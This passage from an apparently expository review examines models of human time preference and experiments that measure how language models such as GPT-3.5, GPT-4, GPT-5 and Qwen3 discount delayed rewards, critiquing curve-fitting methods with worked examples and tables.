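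These percentages describe the shape of discounting, not its level. The researchers chose the 4% step to match the average discounting in their delay experiments, so the similar height of the two curves is no evidence of how much people dislike waiting. Estimates of the level were already in doubt because choices between earlier and later money partly depend on factors other than time preference, as Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Measuring Time Preferences*. For example, a person with savings can spend some today and still collect the larger sum later, so their choice may only show how the offer compares with the bank's interest rate.

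One sign of present bias remained. When the researchers delayed both payments by four or six months without changing the gap between them, the implied yearly discount fell by 4.2 points, whereas the equivalent change in the mirrors raised it by 3.8 points. People also became more patient in the other experiments when both dates were later, and the effect was no larger among those who doubted their answers. Moving both dates together is therefore a better test for present bias than fitting a curve to different delays, although the bias it finds is much smaller than the curve suggests.

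The mirrors could also help explain a language model's choices. If a model values every mirror correctly but still gives hyperbolic answers about delays, calculation errors are an unlikely cause, and imitation of human answers becomes a more likely one.

### Rules that compare amounts with amounts and dates with dates

In the account above, people try to value each option but do it badly. According to another group of theories, people never value the options separately.

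The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 2003 that people choose by looking for similarities. If either the dates or the amounts look alike and the other two don't, people decide by the ones that differ. Someone may choose $50 today over $80 in 100 days because the dates look very different. If both dates are ten years later, they look almost alike, so the same person chooses the $80. A hyperbolic discounter might reverse in the same way, but this person did so without using a discount function.

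Small differences in amount can help distinguish discounting from Rubinstein's similarity rule. Suppose the sooner option is $50 in 7 days, and the later one is either $52 in 12 days or $80 in 82 days. Both later options pay 40 cents for each extra day. A hyperbolic discounter waits for both if the discount parameter k is below about 0.0085 and for neither if it is above that. An exponential discounter who waits for the $80 also waits for the $52, and so does a quasi-hyperbolic one, since none of the payments is immediate. But someone who sees $50 and $52 as the same amount will take the $50 in the first choice and may still wait for the $80 in the second. A discounter could match that pattern only by applying a lower rate to the larger reward, which is again the magnitude effect. Rubinstein's rule doesn't specify when two amounts count as similar, so an analyst can stretch it to cover many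 choices after the fact.

The trade-off model, which the psychologists Marc Scholten and Daniel Read published in 2010, replaces the sharp judgement of similarity with a sliding scale. In its basic form, a person waits when

v(A₂) − v(A₁) > κ [w(D₂) − w(D₁)]

A₁ and A₂ are the sooner and later amounts, D₁ and D₂ are their delays, and κ sets how much time matters. The functions v and w are logarithmic, so each extra dollar or day counts for a little less than the one before. The gap between day 200 and day 300 therefore counts for less than the gap between today and day 100, which again produces reversals. If both functions were linear, the model would describe the earlier agent that demands 50 cents for each day of waiting.

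Psychologists often class such models as heuristics, but this one trades off the amount of money against the delay. Evidence for it therefore counts against discount functions without supporting the idea that people follow something like a 60-day cut-off and ignore the money.

The way amounts are written can also affect choices. Sengupta and Savani (2022), in *The cancellation heuristic in intertemporal choice shifts people's time preferences*, split each reward into a part that was the same in both options and a part that differed. For example, $50 and $80 might become "$45 plus $5" and "$45 plus $35". They expected people to ignore the matching parts and to see a larger gap between $5 and $35 than between $50 and $80, and they report that the split shifted choices. Someone who added up the parts and then discounted the totals would choose the same way with or without the split.

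### A simple formula against discounting

Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, set several of these models against each other. Their own candidate, the intertemporal choice heuristic or ITCH, gives the probability of waiting as

P(later) = L[b₀ + b₁(A₂ − A₁) + b₂(A₂ − A₁)/Ā + b₃(D₂ − D₁) + b₄(D₂ − D₁)/D̄]

L is the logistic function, Ā is the average of the two amounts, and D̄ is the average of the two delays. The formula adds up the differences between the options, both in dollars and days and as percentages. The term b₀ represents a general leaning towards one option. The next table shows how these differences change for a familiar choice.

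| Choice | Extra money | As % of average | Extra delay | As % of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 today or $80 in 100 days | $30 | 46% | 100 days | 200% |
| $50 in 200 days or $80 in 300 days | $30 | 46% | 100 days | 40% |
| $100 today or $160 in 100 days | $60 | 46% | 100 days | 200% |

Moving both dates later by the same amount shrinks the percentage difference in delay, so a person with a negative b₄ becomes more willing to wait. Doubling both amounts raises the dollar difference but doesn't change the percentage difference, so a positive b₁ produces the magnitude effect. A discount function needs additional assumptions to produce both effects.

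*Money Earlier or Later?* reports that the heuristic models predicted held-out choices better than exponential and hyperbolic discounting did, and that the best ones used this mixture of absolute and percentage differences. The discounting models performed close to chance and no better than a baseline model.

Wulff and van den Bos (2018), in *Modeling choices in delay discounting*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the verdict was premature. One of their objections was that the models were not compared on equal terms, because the heuristic models had an extra parameter, b₀, and the discounting models depended on a particular choice rule. They tried the heuristics without b₀ and the discounting models with a different choice rule.

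They also object that Ericson and colleagues pooled everyone's answers before fitting, which makes sense only if everyone decides in the same way. If some people have k = 0.001 and others k = 0.1, a single k describes neither group. The same objection would apply to a study that fitted one curve to the combined answers of several language models.

Their remaining complaint concerns the score, which was mainly the average absolute gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice, with lower being better. Suppose people choose the later option 60% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 60% has an average gap of 0.48, while a model that predicts 100% has a gap of only 0.40, so the score rewards overconfidence. Log-loss, the average negative log-likelihood, favors the correct prediction. It is also better when lower, and it is 0.67 for the 60% prediction and 1.85 for a 99% prediction.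 Log-loss would also have matched how Ericson and colleagues fitted their models, which was by maximum likelihood.

In the reanalysis, models with and without a discount function both predicted choices rather well, and Wulff and van den Bos consider it undecided which kind is better. The 2015 result remains good evidence that a formula without a discount function can compete with discounting, but weak evidence that it predicts choices better.

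### Expectations about the going rate

All of these models assume that people judge an offer only by its contents. Skylark, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *The delay-reward heuristic*, found that people also have prior expectations about how much waiting should pay. They showed participants a choice such as $10 now or $X in a month, and told them that a printing error had hidden part of it. In one study, 333 people guessed the reward from the delay, and in another, 337 people guessed the delay from the reward.

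People guessed larger rewards for longer delays and longer delays for larger rewards. The stated delay explained about 19% of the variation in guessed rewards, and the stated reward explained about 7% of the variation in guessed delays (both on a logarithmic scale). Two preregistered studies in Britain, with 2,138 participants in total, gave the same results.

Each participant then chose between the two options with their own guess filled in. Most waited, whereas about half should have if people expected offers that would leave them indifferent. Fewer people waited as the stated delay grew, so the larger rewards they had imagined did not fully make up for the longer wait.

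People can also imitate a discounter by comparing offers with what they think is the going rate for waiting. Someone who thinks the rate is 50 cents a day and accepts anything better answers as the k = 0.01 discounter does whenever the sooner option is $50 today. The agent that demands 50 cents a day does the same. An experimenter could tell this person from the discounter by starting the session with several generous offers, which should make the person more demanding and leave the discounter unchanged. Skylark and colleagues think people do update their expectations during a session, but they did not test this, or see how people react to offers that differ from their guesses. With a language model, the experimenter can put every question in a fresh conversation, so any expectation about the going rate must come from the model's training or the prompt.

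### The same people a year later

It helps to know how stable people's discount rates are before calling a model's unstable. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, Meier and Sprenger gave visitors to a free tax-preparation site in Boston the same 22 choices in 2007 and 2008. Each choice was between $50 later and a smaller sum, from $14 to $49, sooner. One participant in ten received the payment from one of their choices.

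The estimates for the whole group hardly changed between 2007 and 2008. In 2007, β was 0.712 and the monthly δ was 0.954, and the estimated changes by 2008 were −0.006 and 0.000. These figures come from 1,446 sets of answers, most from people who took part only once. The 203 people who gave usable answers in both years were older and better paid than those who did not return.

| Measure for the 203 people | Correlation between years | Share unchanged |
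|---|---|---|
| Single choices | 0.46 | 73% |
| Row at which the person switched | 0.43 | 43% |
| Present bias (β) | 0.36 | 26% |
| Monthly discount factor (δ) | 0.25 | 30% |

The correlation is lower for fitted parameters than for raw choices. Unrelated answers would agree about half the time if both options were equally popular, so the 73% agreement is less impressive than it looks. About half of the people had a monthly δ within 0.025 of their earlier one, but a difference of 0.025 is large over a year. At δ = 0.954, $100 in a year is worth $57 today, and at 0.929 it is worth $41. In the full sample, 23% of participants took the sooner payment in all 22 choices and 16% always took the later one. These answers are easy to repeat a year later, and a fixed rule would explain them as well as extreme discounting would.

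Changes in income, employment and family size did little to predict whose answers changed, so Meier and Sprenger suspect the cause was error. In their simulations, people with constant preferences and moderate random error showed a correlation of about 0.45 between years, close to the observed figure for single choices. However, more than 99% of those simulated people switched back and forth within a list, compared with only 14% of the real participants, so independent errors on each choice can't be the whole explanation.

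The correlations measure how stable the ranking of different people is, so only the shares can be compared with a single model's results. A model that changes more than 27% of its answers when asked these 22 questions again is less stable than people were after a year. For switch points, a closer comparison is the lists that Enke and colleagues repeated within one session, where 60% of the second answers differed from the first. Those lists moved in $2 steps, so they caught small changes that Meier and Sprenger's lists of seven or eight rows would have missed. The questions in both studies were repeated word for word, so neither study provides a standard for a model whose answer changes when the wording does.

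## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: a model that looks only at the date

People use shortcuts, but a larger reward usually makes them more willing to wait. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Language, Time Preferences, and Consumer Behavior*, found that this was not true of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023. They later added its successor, GPT-4, and *Marketing Science* published the expanded study as *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024). Both models are now several generations old, so the results are of historical interest, but the experiment is still useful because it included a control that most studies of this kind lack.

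### The offers and the prompt

Every question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger number of tokens later. Tokens avoided differences between currencies, and delaying the sooner reward by a month kept present bias out of the comparison. The later reward was 1,000 × (1 + i)^(d/12), where i is a yearly interest rate and d is the extra delay in months. Nine delays and seven interest rates gave 63 offers, including these:

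| Yearly interest | 1 extra month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,004 | 1,024 | 1,050 | 1,102 | 1,157 |
| 50% | 1,034 | 1,224 | 1,500 | 2,250 | 3,375 |
| 100% | 1,059 | 1,414 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 200% | 1,095 | 1,732 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |

Goli and Singh presented each offer to GPT-3.5 in 22 languages and collected 100 answers per offer in each language, 138,600 in total, at the highest temperature setting. They asked each question in a new conversation. GPT-3.5 tended to pick whichever option came first, so they listed the sooner reward first in half the questions and second in the other half.

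The researchers prompted the model to assume it was a survey participant paid in tokens and to answer only "(1)" or "(2)". GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it had no preferences, so they wrote a message into the conversation history in which the model appeared to accept the role. The answers may therefore be those of an imagined respondent, a possibility discussed in a later section.

### Choices that followed the delay and ignored the interest

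GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time. The share was about 30% when the extra delay was under a year and about 12% when it was a year or more. It stayed roughly level as interest rose from 5% to 200%.

Goli and Singh count the drop at one year as evidence against discounting. They argue that when the interest rates on offer are the same at every delay, an exponential or hyperbolic discounter should wait equally often at every delay. That is true of an exponential discounter who never makes mistakes, but not of one who does. They later used this choice rule for GPT-4:

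P(later) = V_later^(1/μ) / (V_later^(1/μ) + V_sooner^(1/μ))

V is again the discounted value, and μ is the amount of noise. Suppose an agent discounts by 200% a year, so that 1,000 tokens in a year are worth 333 today, and has μ = 0.2. Offered 50% interest, it waits an extra month 43% of the time and an extra year only 3% of the time. A drop in waiting as the delay grows is therefore compatible with discounting. But the same agent would wait the extra year 0.5% of the time at 5% interest and 50% of the time at 200%. The evidence against discounting is that the observed rate of waiting stays level as interest rises.

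A regression supports this. Before adjusting for language and delay, each extra 1,000 tokens of reward went with a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of later choices, because the largest rewards came only with the longest delays. When Goli and Singh compared answers within the same language and delay, the share rose by 0.1 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the long delays, since the offers at one extra month ranged only from 1,004 to 1,095 tokens.

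### Two rewards on the same date

A model that cannot compare numbers would also ignore the interest. To test for this, Goli and Singh offered a choice between 1,000 tokens and a larger sum, from 1,041 to 7,376, with both arriving on the same date. They collected 107,800 answers across seven dates and the same 22 languages. GPT-3.5 chose the larger sum 74% of the time, and the share rose by 1.2 percentage points for each extra 1,000 tokens.

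The two experiments together rule out agents that either one alone would leave in play.

| Agent | Different dates: does more money later raise the chance of waiting? | Same date: does it prefer the larger sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounter | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that never reads the amounts | No | No |
| Agent that always takes the larger sum | No, it always waits | Yes |
| Agent that compares dates first | No | Yes |
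| GPT-3.5 | No, and it rarely waits | Yes, 74% of the time |

The first experiment alone could not distinguish an agent that compares dates first from one that ignores amounts entirely, and the control result would fit any agent that discounts later outcomes. Both results together fit only an agent that follows a lexicographic rule, using the amounts when the dates are tied and otherwise ignoring them.

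The contrast is real but modest. With 24 extra months, the later rewards ranged from 1,102 to 9,000 tokens, similar to the range in the control. If amounts had mattered as much as they did in the control, the share of later choices would have risen by 9 or 10 points across that range, but the regression implies a rise of less than one point.

GPT-3.5 was also very noisy. In the control, it took less money for no benefit in 26% of its answers. Position bias of a fixed strength cannot explain both this result and the 22% of later choices in the main experiment. It could explain the control result if the model picked by position about half the time and otherwise chose correctly, but the model would then have chosen the later option at least 26% of the time in the main experiment.

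A strict date-first rule predicts 0% and 100% instead of 22% and 74%. Goli and Singh therefore use a looser definition, under which choices may be random but must not depend on the amounts unless the dates are the same. That definition also covers an agent that has a cut-off for delay and looks at the amounts only to break ties. GPT-3.5 behaved somewhat more like this agent than like one that simply prefers the earlier date. Delay explained about 5% of the variation in its choices overall, but well under 1% within either the delays shorter than a year or those of a year or more, so most of the change came between six months and a year. An agent that simply prefers the earlier date would treat those two delays the same.

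### What a discount rate would have meant

Goli and Singh did not estimate a discount rate for GPT-3.5, but an analyst who saw only that it waited 22% of the time could have. A consistent discounter with a rate just under 100% a year accepts the two highest interest rates and waits 29% of the time. With a rate just over 100%, it accepts only the highest and waits 14% of the time. GPT-3.5's figure falls between the two, which suggests a rate of about 100%. At that rate, the model would refuse 50% interest and accept 200%, but it responded to both in much the same way.

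Fitting the formula to the individual answers would have revealed the problem. If choices don't depend on interest at all, the fit keeps improving as the discount rate and the noise grow together, and neither has a finite estimate. If raising interest from 5% to 200% moved the share of later choices at a one-year delay only from 11.5% to 12.5%, the discount rate would have to be several hundred billion percent a year. Even with that rate, the formula would predict 46% later choices at one extra month, well above the 30% or so that GPT-3.5 showed at short delays.

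The largest offer multiplied the reward by 27 over three years. An agent that holds out for a hundredfold reward would also have refused it, so the experiment cannot rule out a very impatient discounter who makes random mistakes. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) provides evidence that a larger reward would not have made the model wait. It tested a later version of GPT-3.5, from June 2023, by offering $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years, or a sum between $0 and $1,000 now. In some cases GPT-3.5 preferred $0 now. A date-first rule always produces that choice, but no discount rate can, because any later payment is worth more than nothing.

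Ross and colleagues interpreted the choice as a failure to understand the time value of money and excluded the model from their estimates. Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 made the same choice. The experiment had no same-date control, so it cannot show whether these models compared dates first or misread the question.

### GPT-4 responds to the interest

GPT-4 chose the later reward only 16% of the time, less often than GPT-3.5. By that measure it was less patient, but it chose the later reward more often when the interest rate was higher, so Goli and Singh considered it reasonable to estimate a discount rate for GPT-4.

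They pooled the languages into two groups. In 12 of them, including English and French, speakers generally have to mark the future with a word such as "will". In the other 10, including German and Mandarin, speakers can use the present tense, as in the German for "I go to the cinema tomorrow". The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the yearly discount rate.

| How GPT-4 answered | Later reward chosen | Rate, future tense optional | Rate, future tense required |
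|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 16% | 172–195% | 195–221% |
| Reasoning first, then choice | 34.5% | 121–137% | 130–147% |

The human experiments that Goli and Singh cite all found discount rates below 100%. GPT-4's rate remained higher than people's when money replaced tokens. With dollars in English, its rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in human studies. With kroner in Danish, it was 129%, compared with 25% and 28% for people in Denmark. Ross and colleagues, who used dollars and made one option immediate, also found that GPT-4 discounted more steeply than people. In their experiment, GPT-4 passed the checks that GPT-3.5 failed.

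GPT-4's impatience is better established than the exact rates. The highest interest rate offered was 200%, so an estimate near or above 200% puts the point of indifference at the edge of the tested range or outside it. Estimates there depend heavily on the assumed formula, and Goli and Singh fitted only the exponential function.

A rising response to interest also doesn't prove that GPT-4 was weighing amount against delay. Consider an agent that waits whenever the later reward is at least double the sooner one, however long the wait. It accepts 13 of the 63 offers, or 21%. It accepts none at 25% interest or below, two of the nine at 50%, and four of the nine at 100%. Plotted against interest alone, its choices would look like those of a noisy discounter. Breaking them down by delay would reveal the rule, because the agent refuses 200% interest over six months but accepts 50% over two years.

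### Asking for an explanation first

When Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to think step by step before choosing, it chose the later option about twice as often and responded more strongly to interest. Its estimated discount rates moved closer to human ones, though participants in most of the human studies did not have to explain their choices. Goli and Singh note that introspection can change people's decisions too.

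The discount formula describes these explained choices poorly. At a rate between 121% and 147%, only the offers at 200% interest are worth waiting for, and they make up one seventh (14%) of the questions. GPT-4 waited 34.5% of the time, so at least 20 of those 34.5 percentage points, more than half of its later choices, must come from offers it should have refused under the fitted formula. This suggests that the formula leaves out something that affected GPT-4's choices.

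The researchers used a topic model, which statistically groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the words of the explanations into themes. The explanations discussed risk and uncertainty more when delays were longer. When interest was higher, they discussed other investments less and urgent needs more. In one reply, GPT-4 chose 1,562 tokens in 25 months over 1,000 in one month after discussing whether tokens might gain or lose value. That concern is about an unfamiliar currency as well as a delay, so part of the measured impatience may be distrust of tokens. The reply is weak evidence for this, though, as is any model's account of its own choice.

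### Differences between languages

Some economists believe that people whose language requires a future tense feel more distant from the future and save less. A 2013 study by Keith Chen found that speakers of such languages do save less. GPT-3.5 chose the later outcome 2.8 percentage points less often in the languages that require a future tense, which fits this pattern. GPT-4's discount rates, in the table above, differ in the same direction.

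For GPT-3.5, the difference associated with grammatical tense cannot reflect patience in the sense of a discount rate, because the model did not trade time against money. The difference is also small compared with others between languages. The model chose the later option 37.2% of the time in Malay and 6.6% in Russian, and grammatical tense accounts for less than 3% of the variation between languages.

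Goli and Singh report a standard error of 0.7 points for the 2.8-point difference, counting each combination of language, delay and interest as an independent observation. But tense varies only between the 22 languages. The paper's regressions imply that the languages' shares have a standard deviation of around 8 or 9 points, so the standard error for comparing 10 languages with 12 is nearly 4 points, more than the difference. For GPT-4's explained answers, the two confidence intervals overlap, and the gap between the estimates is about 1.7 standard errors if the estimates are independent.

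The order of the languages from least to most patient also changed a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 explained its answers. If the models had absorbed a stable trait from each language's speakers, the order should have changed less. GPT-4's explanations also don't clearly support the risk-based account that Goli and Singh suggest. Fear of risk would be a reason to take the sooner reward, but GPT-4 mentioned risk about 21% less in languages that require a future tense.

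Text patterns are the more likely source, since changing the language changes every word of the prompt and the writing that the model draws on. German would allow a cleaner test, because a German prompt can express the same offer with or without a future tense. Goli and Singh conclude that taking preferences directly from a model's answers could mislead researchers, and that the models are more useful for suggesting hypotheses to test on people.

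### Whether later models changed the result

Newer models do respond to the amount offered, and many are far more patient. *EconEvals* (2025) tested 16 models, with data collected up to January 2026, on choices between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The yearly interest rates that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave newer models a standard questionnaire and likewise found discount rates lower than people's.

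A date-first rule cannot produce the *EconEvals* results. GPT-5's implied rate was between 4.7% and 5.4% at all four delays, so it switched to the later payment at about $100.45 for a one-month wait and about $128 for a five-year wait. With a fixed cut-off for either delay or amount, the switching point would not rise with the delay. GPT-5's choices also closely matched a clean switch at a single interest rate, scoring at least 0.97 out of 1 at every delay. However, the model may have been comparing each offer with an ordinary savings rate, which need not reflect any preference about time.

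These experiments are not exact replications. The *EconEvals* prompt asked the model to choose on behalf of a user and give its reasons, used dollars, and made the sooner payment immediate. GPT-4's rate fell when it explained its answers, so some of the drop from over 100% to around 5% may be due to the prompt rather than the model. The improvement is also not uniform, since *Sparks of Rationality* found irregular choice surfaces in most of the newer models it tested. Running Goli and Singh's original prompt and the same-date control on a current model would show how much of the change is due to the model.

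## Newer models: fitted discount curves against the full pattern of choices

If a model responds to the size of the reward, researchers can fit a discount curve to its choices. Studies of newer models that reduce the choices to a curve or a label often report human-like discounting. But when researchers plotted every combination of delay and reward, most of the newer models they tested showed no orderly discounting.

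### Hyperbolic curves in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. At each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the multiple at which the model was as likely to wait as not. Dividing 1 by that multiple gives the weight the model places on money at that delay. For example, a model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,500 in 15 months gives money in 15 months a weight of 0.4. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to these weights and compared their average errors.

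For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola fitted the weights closely and the exponential fitted them poorly. Across other models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went with a better fit for the hyperbola and a worse fit for the exponential. The main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve.

This exclusion removes the models that follow the simplest rules. An agent that never waits more than two months accepts every offer at one and two months, even $500 later in place of $1,000 now, and refuses every offer after that. At each delay, its share of later choices never crosses 50% as the reward rises, so it has no indifference points. GPT-3.5, which ignored the interest offered, would probably have had none either. The result therefore describes the shape of discounting in models that appear to discount, but is little evidence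 of how many models do.

A hyperbola can also fit better than an exponential when delay has no effect on an agent's choices. Consider an agent that waits for $2,000 or more, however long the delay. Its weight is 0.5 at every delay. If an analyst fits both functions at 1, 6, 12, 24, 36 and 60 months, the best hyperbola misses by 0.21 on average and the best exponential by 0.25. GPT-4o cannot be following this rule, because the hyperbola came close to its weights, but a better fit than the exponential is not enough to show discounting.

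Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape that these models put considerable weight on the future, but that weight also depends on the discount rate. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 per month gives money in five years a weight of 0.14, while an exponential agent that discounts by 1% a month gives it 0.55. The hyperbolic agent puts more weight on the distant future only when the two curves agree at short delays. For example, an exponential curve that matches this hyperbola at one year falls to 0.02 at five years.

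The hyperbolic shape could also come from calculation errors, as Enke and colleagues found in people, because a model that replies with a single letter can't write out the compound interest calculation. But more capable models should make fewer such errors, and in this study they looked more hyperbolic, not less. That trend would fit better if more capable models imitate human answers more closely. The trend may also have ended, or may depend on the prompt, since *EconEvals* found that GPT-5's implied interest rate hardly changed between delays of one month and five years, a pattern consistent with exponential discounting.

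### What a curve can hide

A discount curve uses one number for each delay, so it cannot show whether the choices behind that number were orderly. Any discounter should obey two rules, whatever its discount function. It should never become less willing to wait when the later reward gets larger, or when the delay gets shorter. The invented agent in the next table breaks both rules. The percentages show how often it waits instead of taking $1,000 now.

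| Later reward | After 6 months | After 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| $819 | 0% | – |
| $1,024 | 10% | – |
| $1,280 | 60% | 0% |
| $1,600 | 50% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 40% | 60% |
| $2,500 | 90% | 50% |
| $3,125 | 100% | 40% |
| $3,906 | – | 90% |
| $4,883 | – | 100% |

The agent waits six months for $1,280 more often than for $2,000, and it waits for $2,000 more often when the delay is 15 months than when it is six. Yet logistic curves fitted to the logarithm of the reward cross 50% at exactly $1,600 for the six-month delay and $2,500 for the 15-month delay, because the inconsistent answers on either side cancel out. The resulting discount weights, 0.625 and 0.4, lie exactly on the hyperbola with k = 0.1 per month. The same inconsistencies could occur at every other delay without adding any error to the hyperbola's fit.

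Finding such violations takes more data than fitting the curve. Mazeika and colleagues collected ten answers per offer in most of their experiments. With so few answers, a drop from six choices of the later outcome to four could easily be chance, whereas a drop from 60 to 40 out of 100 would be hard to dismiss. Their design does include one direct check, since no discounter should ever choose $500 later over $1,000 now.

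Before fitting their hyperbola, Ross and colleagues ran a related check of whether the value a model placed on a delayed payment kept falling as the delay grew. This catches models whose curves rise with delay, but the invented agent would pass because its weight falls from 0.625 to 0.4. The agent's choices are disordered, but the weights calculated from them don't show it.

### A well-known reversal, asked 100 times

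In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested for hyperbolic discounting without fitting a curve. They gave 12 models, released between 2022 and 2024, 16 questions based on psychologists' studies of people. The question about time comes from an example in a 2002 review of research on time preference. In the usual version of this test, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day for $110 if both payments were a month away.

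The researchers classified an answer as rational if it matched what an agent with consistent preferences would choose, human-like if it was irrational but matched the most common human answer, and "other" if it was neither. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. These are the results on the discounting question for the four largest recent models in the study.

| Model | Rational | Human-like |
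|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

The near-unanimous answers show only that each model responds consistently to one question, not that it has a consistent discount rate. If the "rational" label requires only the same choice at both dates, it also fits an agent that always takes the earlier payment, one that always takes the larger sum, and most hyperbolic discounters. With $100 and $110 a day apart, a hyperbolic agent switches its choice between the two dates only if k is above 0.1 per day, a rate at which $1,000 in a year is worth less than $27 today. GPT-4's answers therefore don't conflict with the hyperbolic curve that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

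The human-like answers are just as hard to interpret. A mild present bias is enough to make a quasi-hyperbolic agent reverse its preference on these amounts, since β only has to be below about 0.91. A model could also have learned the answer from a textbook, because the example has been in print for more than two decades and usually comes with an explanation of what people choose.

Across all six questions about preferences, the newer large models were about 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to give a rational answer and 27 points more likely to give a human-like one. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback is part of the reason. The shift towards human-like answers resembles the trend towards hyperbolic curves, and imitation of people could explain both. But five of the six questions concern risk or uncertainty, so the average is weak evidence about time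 preferences.

### What an orderly choice surface looks like

*Sparks of Rationality*, which plotted every combination, tested six open models: Qwen3 at 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion, and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, only one of which reasons before it answers. The researchers ran both Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, making eight variants in total.

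In one set of questions, the later reward was about $25, $55 or $85 and arrived after 7 to 180 days. The alternative was a smaller sum today, which ranged from $11 to $24 when the later reward was about $25. Another set used seven pairs of amounts, from $6 versus $7 to $40 versus $57, and delayed the sooner payment in some questions. The researchers prompted the model to choose while "weighing the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait". They asked each question in the first set with the two options in both orders, and always used the model's most probable output.

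They then fitted a surface to all the choices:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))

Here d is the extra delay in days and r is the premium, the extra reward as a share of the sooner one. A later reward of $25 against $20 today has a premium of 25%. For a discounter, b₂ is positive and b₁ is negative.

The surface is easiest to read by drawing the line where the model is equally likely to choose either option, with delay (d) on the horizontal axis and premium (r) on the vertical. The line's slope is −b₁/b₂. A hyperbolic discounter offered money today waits whenever r is greater than kd, so its line is straight, with slope k. An exponential discounter's line curves upwards, and simple rules produce different patterns.

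| Agent | The 50% line |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter, k = 0.01 per day | Rises by 1 percentage point of premium per day |
| Never waits more than 60 days | Vertical at 60 days |
| Waits for any premium of 50% or more | Level at 50% |
| Always picks the option listed first | None, since the average over both orders is 50% everywhere |

The slope alone can mislead. For example, both coefficients of the picker's surface are close to zero, so dividing one by the other can give a line that slopes in any direction. The slope is interpretable only when the data clearly distinguish both coefficients from zero.

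The fitted surface would hide the reversals in the earlier table, as the logistic curves did, because its formula gives each coefficient a single sign. Comparing pairs of choices directly avoids this problem. A model that takes $25 in 14 days over $12 today should also take $25 in 7 days over $11 today, because the wait is shorter and the sum it gives up is smaller. An analyst can count how often a model breaks this rule without assuming any discount function.

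### Surfaces that slope the wrong way

Several of the disorderly surfaces came from variants that reason. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, the 50% line sloped down, so the model needed less compensation for a longer wait. Neither a positive discount rate nor a cut-off for delay or premium can produce that slope, so the result is evidence against both discounting and the simple rules.

Qwen3-8B came closest to an orderly surface, with or without reasoning. It required larger premiums for longer delays, although it discounted only weakly over short ones. It also needed a substantial premium before it became likely to wait at all, which a fixed discount rate doesn't predict. Turning reasoning on changed the premiums it required, so even this model did not have a single discount schedule.

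The researchers also plotted the share of later choices against the premium per day of waiting (r/d). A hyperbolic discounter who could have money today waits whenever r/d is greater than k, so this ratio determines its choice. Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 often responded weakly or irregularly to the ratio. The Llama models, which do not reason before answering, responded more regularly. These comparisons covered models in their normal state and models steered towards sadness.

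### Why reasoning improved consistency but not discounting

The same study found that reasoning made models more consistent on a different set of questions, where the variants that reason satisfied four axioms of rational choice more often than the others. Completeness requires a definite preference between any two options, regardless of their order. Transitivity requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Continuity requires the model to switch to a gamble at some point as its odds improve. Independence requires that adding the same extra chance to both options doesn't reverse the choice.

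None of the axioms requires a model to prefer earlier payments, so a model can satisfy all four and still have a surface that slopes down. Suppose an agent values a payment of A dollars at A × (1 + 0.002D), where D is the delay in days. It chooses $95 in 60 days over $100 today because it values the delayed payment at $106.40. If it ranks gambles by the average of these values, it satisfies every axiom, even though it always prefers to receive a given payment later.

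The tests could also miss an agent that compares dates first. The continuity axiom rules out such lexicographic rules, but its test used gambles without dates. One version told the model to maximise its money and offered it $20 for certain or a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. The model can answer this by arithmetic, since the gamble pays more on average once the chance of $30 passes 50%. Reasoning helps with such calculations, and a later section describes how it pushes models towards maximising expected money.

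A choice between sooner and later money has no such answer unless the model assumes an interest rate. The study reproduces a long piece of reasoning by Qwen3-8B about $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model assumed a rate of 0.05% a day, which it took to be 6% a year (it is about 20%), and calculated that $100 would grow to only $100.05, making it clearly better to wait. It then wrote that the question gave no interest rate, and eventually answered "Indifferent". If a model makes up a rate for each question, or sometimes uses none, its choices won't form an orderly surface even when each calculation is correct.

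This is a single example, and it comes from the model with the most orderly pattern of choices. The written reasoning also may not have produced the answer. When the researchers asked the same model to choose between $20 and $30 with no delay, it wrote that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Models, prompts and questions as explanations

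| | Mazeika and colleagues | *Sparks of Rationality* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o and others that gave a consistent curve | Six open models, including those with irregular choices |
| Sooner reward | $1,000 | $6 to $80 |
| Later reward | 0.5 to 30 times the sooner one | 1.02 to 2.4 times the sooner one |
| Delay | 1 to 60 months | 7 to 180 days |
| Analysis | One indifference point per delay | One surface for all choices |

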